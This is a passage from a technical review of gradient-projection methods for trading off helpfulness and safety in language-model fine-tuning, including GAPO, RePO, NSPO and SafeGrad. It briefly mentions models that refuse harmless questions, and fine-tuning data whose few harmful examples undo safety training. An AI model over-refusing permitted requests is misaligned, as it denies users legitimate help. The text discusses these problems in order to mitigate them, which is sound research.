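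With two objectives, GAPO reduces to rules described earlier. For $p=1$, the shortest average of two unit vectors is their midpoint, so GAPO is the normalised sum. For $p=2$ and conflicting gradients, the weight on safety is the same as in symmetric projection. The GAPO experiments therefore compare MGDA, the normalised sum and symmetric projection on a language model, although Li and colleagues don't present them that way.

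They trained Mistral-7B with PPO and scored its answers with the same reward and cost models used in training. In the table, harmlessness is the negative of the average cost. The cost limit for Safe RLHF is zero.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Safety cost only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
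| Safe RLHF (multiplier) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL (adaptive reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ (normalised sum) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ (symmetric projection) | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both GAPO versions beat Safe RLHF on both scores. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF's multiplier shrank quickly because the starting model already met the limit. That would explain why harmlessness hardly improved, but a small multiplier should also have let helpfulness rise much further than 5.02. GAPO's policies satisfy the same limit and are more helpful, so this run of Safe RLHF was far from the constrained optimum. A better comparison would tune the multiplier and set Safe RLHF's limit to the safety cost that GAPO reached.

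The gain over MGDA seems to come from rescaling the gradients, since MGDA already improves both objectives when they conflict. Fast RL, which only adjusts the weights in a sum of rewards, roughly matched MGDA on this dataset and beat it on both scores on a second one. Another version, P-GAPO, sums normalised gradients using weights chosen by the user and, like the first version, does not test whether the gradients conflict. It did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were balanced and slightly worse when they were lopsided.

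### Preference pairs and other rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied CAGrad to separate DPO losses for each objective. They found that CAGrad's correction could shift the update too far towards an objective the user cares little about, so they capped each correction weight at the user's own weight for that objective. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The cap lowers the safety correction weight to 0.2, which reduces safety's share of the correction from 90 to 67 per cent.

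Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with three families of models. They prove that training converges to a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, as training on a plain weighted sum would. Any advantage over the weighted sum must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point or making faster progress in a short training run.

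*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) compares its own version of MGDA with equal weights for fine-tuning Gemma-2-2b on four DPO losses, covering helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. MGDA did slightly better on each objective, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points in wins minus losses against reference answers. None of the four is a safety cost, so the objectives may have conflicted less than helpfulness and safety do.

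*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetric projection to train an agent with one reward for its reasoning and another for its use of software tools. It also applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns. With this restriction alone, the agent completed 21 of 95 tasks, and adding projection raised this to 25. Successes on travel tasks rose from 1 to 6, more than the overall gain of 4, while leisure and lifestyle tasks each had two fewer successes. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance.

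Du and colleagues acknowledge that projection makes each modified gradient perpendicular to the other original gradient but doesn't guarantee steady improvement once steps have finite size, gradients are noisy and the loss includes other terms. It also doesn't stop later gradients from conflicting. In their measurements, accumulated conflict ended higher with projection than with the token restriction alone.

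### When the average hides unsafe prompts

A CMDP limits the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has 5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe.

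The safety gradient has the same weakness. Suppose the safety gradients for two prompts are $(4,0)$ and $(-2,2)$, with average $(1,1)$, and the reward gradient is $(1,-2)$. The reward gradient conflicts with the average, so projection changes it to $(1.5,-1.5)$. The table shows the change in cost per unit of step size.

| Update | Cost of prompt 1 | Cost of prompt 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
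| Reward gradient | −4 | +6 | +1 |
| Projected reward gradient | −6 | +6 | 0 |

Projection does nothing for the second prompt. It keeps the average constant by making the first prompt safer still.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a safe answer earns no credit. For answers with a cost of zero or less, the update follows the reward gradient alone. For unsafe answers it follows

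$$\frac{g_r+\lambda g_s}{1+\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ grows with the average rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The table gives the results according to the cost and reward models.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
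| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost is far below zero, but almost a quarter of the answers are unsafe. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts and rated fewer of them safe, but it ranked the methods in the same order. On Llama3.2-3B, it rated 69 per cent of RePO's answers safe and 46 per cent of Safe RLHF's.

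RePO still averages over the unsafe answers. If one cost falls from 5 to 4 while another rises from 5 to 6, the penalty stays the same. But the penalty reaches zero only when every answer is safe, so training continues to penalize any that remain unsafe. RePO doesn't project gradients, but its rectified cost could define $g_s$ in a projection method. Safe prompts would then no longer offset harm on unsafe ones.

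### Protecting general ability from safety training

The same operation can protect usefulness from safety training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, train on a safety reward alone and project its gradient away from directions that affect general tasks. Their method, NSPO, works as follows:

1. Run the original model on 1,000 general prompts about common sense, mathematics and code, and collect the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$.
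2. Find the directions in which these inputs hardly vary from zero, meaning the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below 0.0005. Let $P$ be the projection onto them.
3. During training, replace the safety gradient $G$ for each weight matrix with $GP$.

Because $PK\approx0$, the new weights give $(W+\eta GP)K\approx WK$, so the layer's output on the general prompts barely changes. For a linear layer this holds for any step size $\eta$, whereas projecting against another gradient protects an objective only to first order. It also holds for each collected input separately, rather than only on average. However, the optimiser must preserve the projected direction, and one that rescales individual parameters would not.

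Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on two models that already had safety training. The attack columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. BFPO is a preference method that trains on both safety and general data.

| Model | Method | HarmBench attacks | SORRY-Bench attacks | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| | Safe RLHF | 41.3 | 44.8 | 13.2 |
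| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 |
| | Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 |
| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 75.1 |

Safe RLHF is a weak baseline here too, since it made both models more vulnerable on HarmBench and much worse at mathematics. The ablation is better evidence for projection. Niu and colleagues ran the underlying algorithm, GRPO, with the same safety reward and no projection. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but lost general ability. With the penalty, they kept their ability but became less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. The ablation therefore shows that projection beats a KL penalty, but it doesn't include a weighted sum of the safety reward and a general-task reward, so it doesn't show whether projection beats well-chosen weights.

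Two other methods also project against a set of directions instead of a single average gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the main directions of gradients on general data from each safety gradient. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous. When training the model to answer such questions, its method removes the main directions of the gradients that teach the model to refuse harmful ones. The paper reports a relative reduction in over-refusal of up to 14 per cent compared with the next best method, with slightly better safety.

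These methods and NSPO project at every update, not only when the gradients conflict. *CORD* distinguishes projecting only under conflict, which prevents harm to the protected objective, from always projecting, which also removes any part of the update that would have helped it.

### SafeGrad: fine-tuning on a customer's data

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service train a model on data that the customer supplies. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, assume that the provider holds a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe replies. At each step, SafeGrad does the following:

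1. Compute the user gradient $g_u$, which improves the customer's task, on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient $g_s$ on a batch of the trusted data. It reduces the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model in training.
3. If $g_u\cdot g_s<0$, remove from $g_u$ its component along $g_s$.
4. Update along $g_u^++\rho\,g_s$, where $g_u^+$ is the user gradient after step 3 and $\rho$ is usually 1.

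The projection is one-sided, so it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. The added term $\rho g_s$ restores safety, whereas projection alone would only avoid making it worse to first order. The KL loss uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which gives more information than training on the single correct reply.

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as they raised the share of harmful examples. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when they made up 25 per cent of the data and −0.16 when they made up all of it. The conflict grows with the share of harmful examples, but the largest angle between the gradients is only about 99 degrees.

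In the main test, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from a sentiment task. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 1,000 harmful prompts for three proportions of harmful data, and the average accuracy on the sentiment task. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data, and Lisa alternates between the two datasets. BESA ties safe behaviour to a hidden trigger, and PTST adds a safety instruction only after training.

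| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad was also the safest method on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where on average 2.9 and 5.8 per cent of replies were unsafe. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 66.2 per cent, against 60.0 for plain fine-tuning. The KL loss may have helped on these problems by keeping the model close to the original.

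### How much of this comes from projection?

When the gradients conflict, and with $k=|\cos\phi|$ as before, SafeGrad's update is the same as

$$g_u+\left(\rho+k\,\frac{\|g_u\|}{\|g_s\|}\right)g_s.$$

When the two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.05, projection raises the weight on safety from 1 to 1.05. This small change can hardly explain a drop in unsafe replies from over 40 per cent to 4 per cent. When Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the rate of unsafe replies only fell from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent.

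Projection matters more if the safety gradient is short compared with the user gradient. This is likely early in training, because the KL loss and its gradient are zero before the first update. If the user gradient were 100 times as long as the safety gradient, the same cosine would raise the safety gradient's weight from 1 to 6. The main experiments don't include a run with the KL loss but without projection, which is needed to tell how much projection matters.

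The loss itself clearly matters. With only ten trusted examples, SafeGrad gave 4.6 per cent unsafe replies using the KL loss and 31.5 per cent using ordinary training on the safe replies. When 20 per cent of the data was harmful, projection with the ordinary loss gave 11.7 per cent unsafe replies, compared with 32.7 per cent for SafeInstr. Even this gap may not come from projection, because SafeGrad uses a full batch of trusted examples at every step, while trusted examples make up about 9 per cent of SafeInstr's data.

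SafeGrad and MCPDisCo both use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient and mixes in earlier gradients, so the actual step may not be perpendicular to $g_s$. Yi and colleagues plot a cosine of exactly zero after projection, but this follows from the projection formula and doesn't show how the step affected safety.

Each time the two gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks one at random to project, so that neither objective always has priority. As with other one-sided projections, a single update can still harm the objective whose gradient was projected.

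### Memory, time and layers

Storing one extra gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. SafeGrad avoids most of this memory use by training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With matrices of the size SafeGrad uses, a gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 40 megabytes.

SafeGrad still requires extra computation. Yi and colleagues measured resource use as GPU memory multiplied by time. Plain fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with the ordinary loss used 14.4, and SafeGrad with the KL loss used 27.7. The last figure includes memory for a separate copy of the original model. With LoRA, one could avoid storing that copy by switching off the added matrices to recover the original model's predictions, but this would still require the extra pass.

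NSPO takes much less computation because it computes $P$ once and then needs only one gradient per update. Compared with GRPO without a KL penalty, it took 5 to 8 per cent more time per step and about 5 per cent more memory. It was faster than standard GRPO, which has to run the original model to compute the KL penalty.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, estimate that projecting at every step often takes two to three times as much compute as ordinary training. Their alternative uses a small model to find training examples whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to a protected gradient, then trains the large model on those examples in the usual way. This relies on the two models having similar gradient angles and on the protected gradient staying relevant throughout training.

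Another way to save memory is to use the gradients of only some of the weights. GAPO uses the last layer's gradients in place of the full ones, which can miss a conflict. If the last layer contributes +1 to the inner product and the other layers contribute −4, the full gradients conflict even though the last layer's gradients agree.

Projecting layer by layer uses all the weights but is stricter than a single test over the whole model. Suppose one layer contributes −3 to the dot product used to detect conflict and another contributes +5. The total is +2, so there is no conflict by the single test. A layerwise rule would still project the first layer's reward gradient, giving up some reward to prevent harm that the second layer already offsets.

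### The data behind the safety gradient

A safety gradient protects against the kinds of harm in the data used to compute it. SafeGrad worked about as well with 20 trusted examples as with 200, but Yi and colleagues drew both the trusted examples and the harmful training examples from an extended version of the BeaverTails dataset, and took the test prompts from BeaverTails itself. A provider does not know in advance what kinds of harm a customer's data will contain. A harder test would leave some kinds of harm out of the trusted examples and include them in the harmful training examples.

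The number and choice of prompts used to compute the projection also affect the balance between usefulness and safety, so they need tuning much as a weight between the two would. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general prompts for NSPO from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because the safety update had fewer directions left. Prompts from a mixture of subjects protected general ability better than prompts from any one subject.
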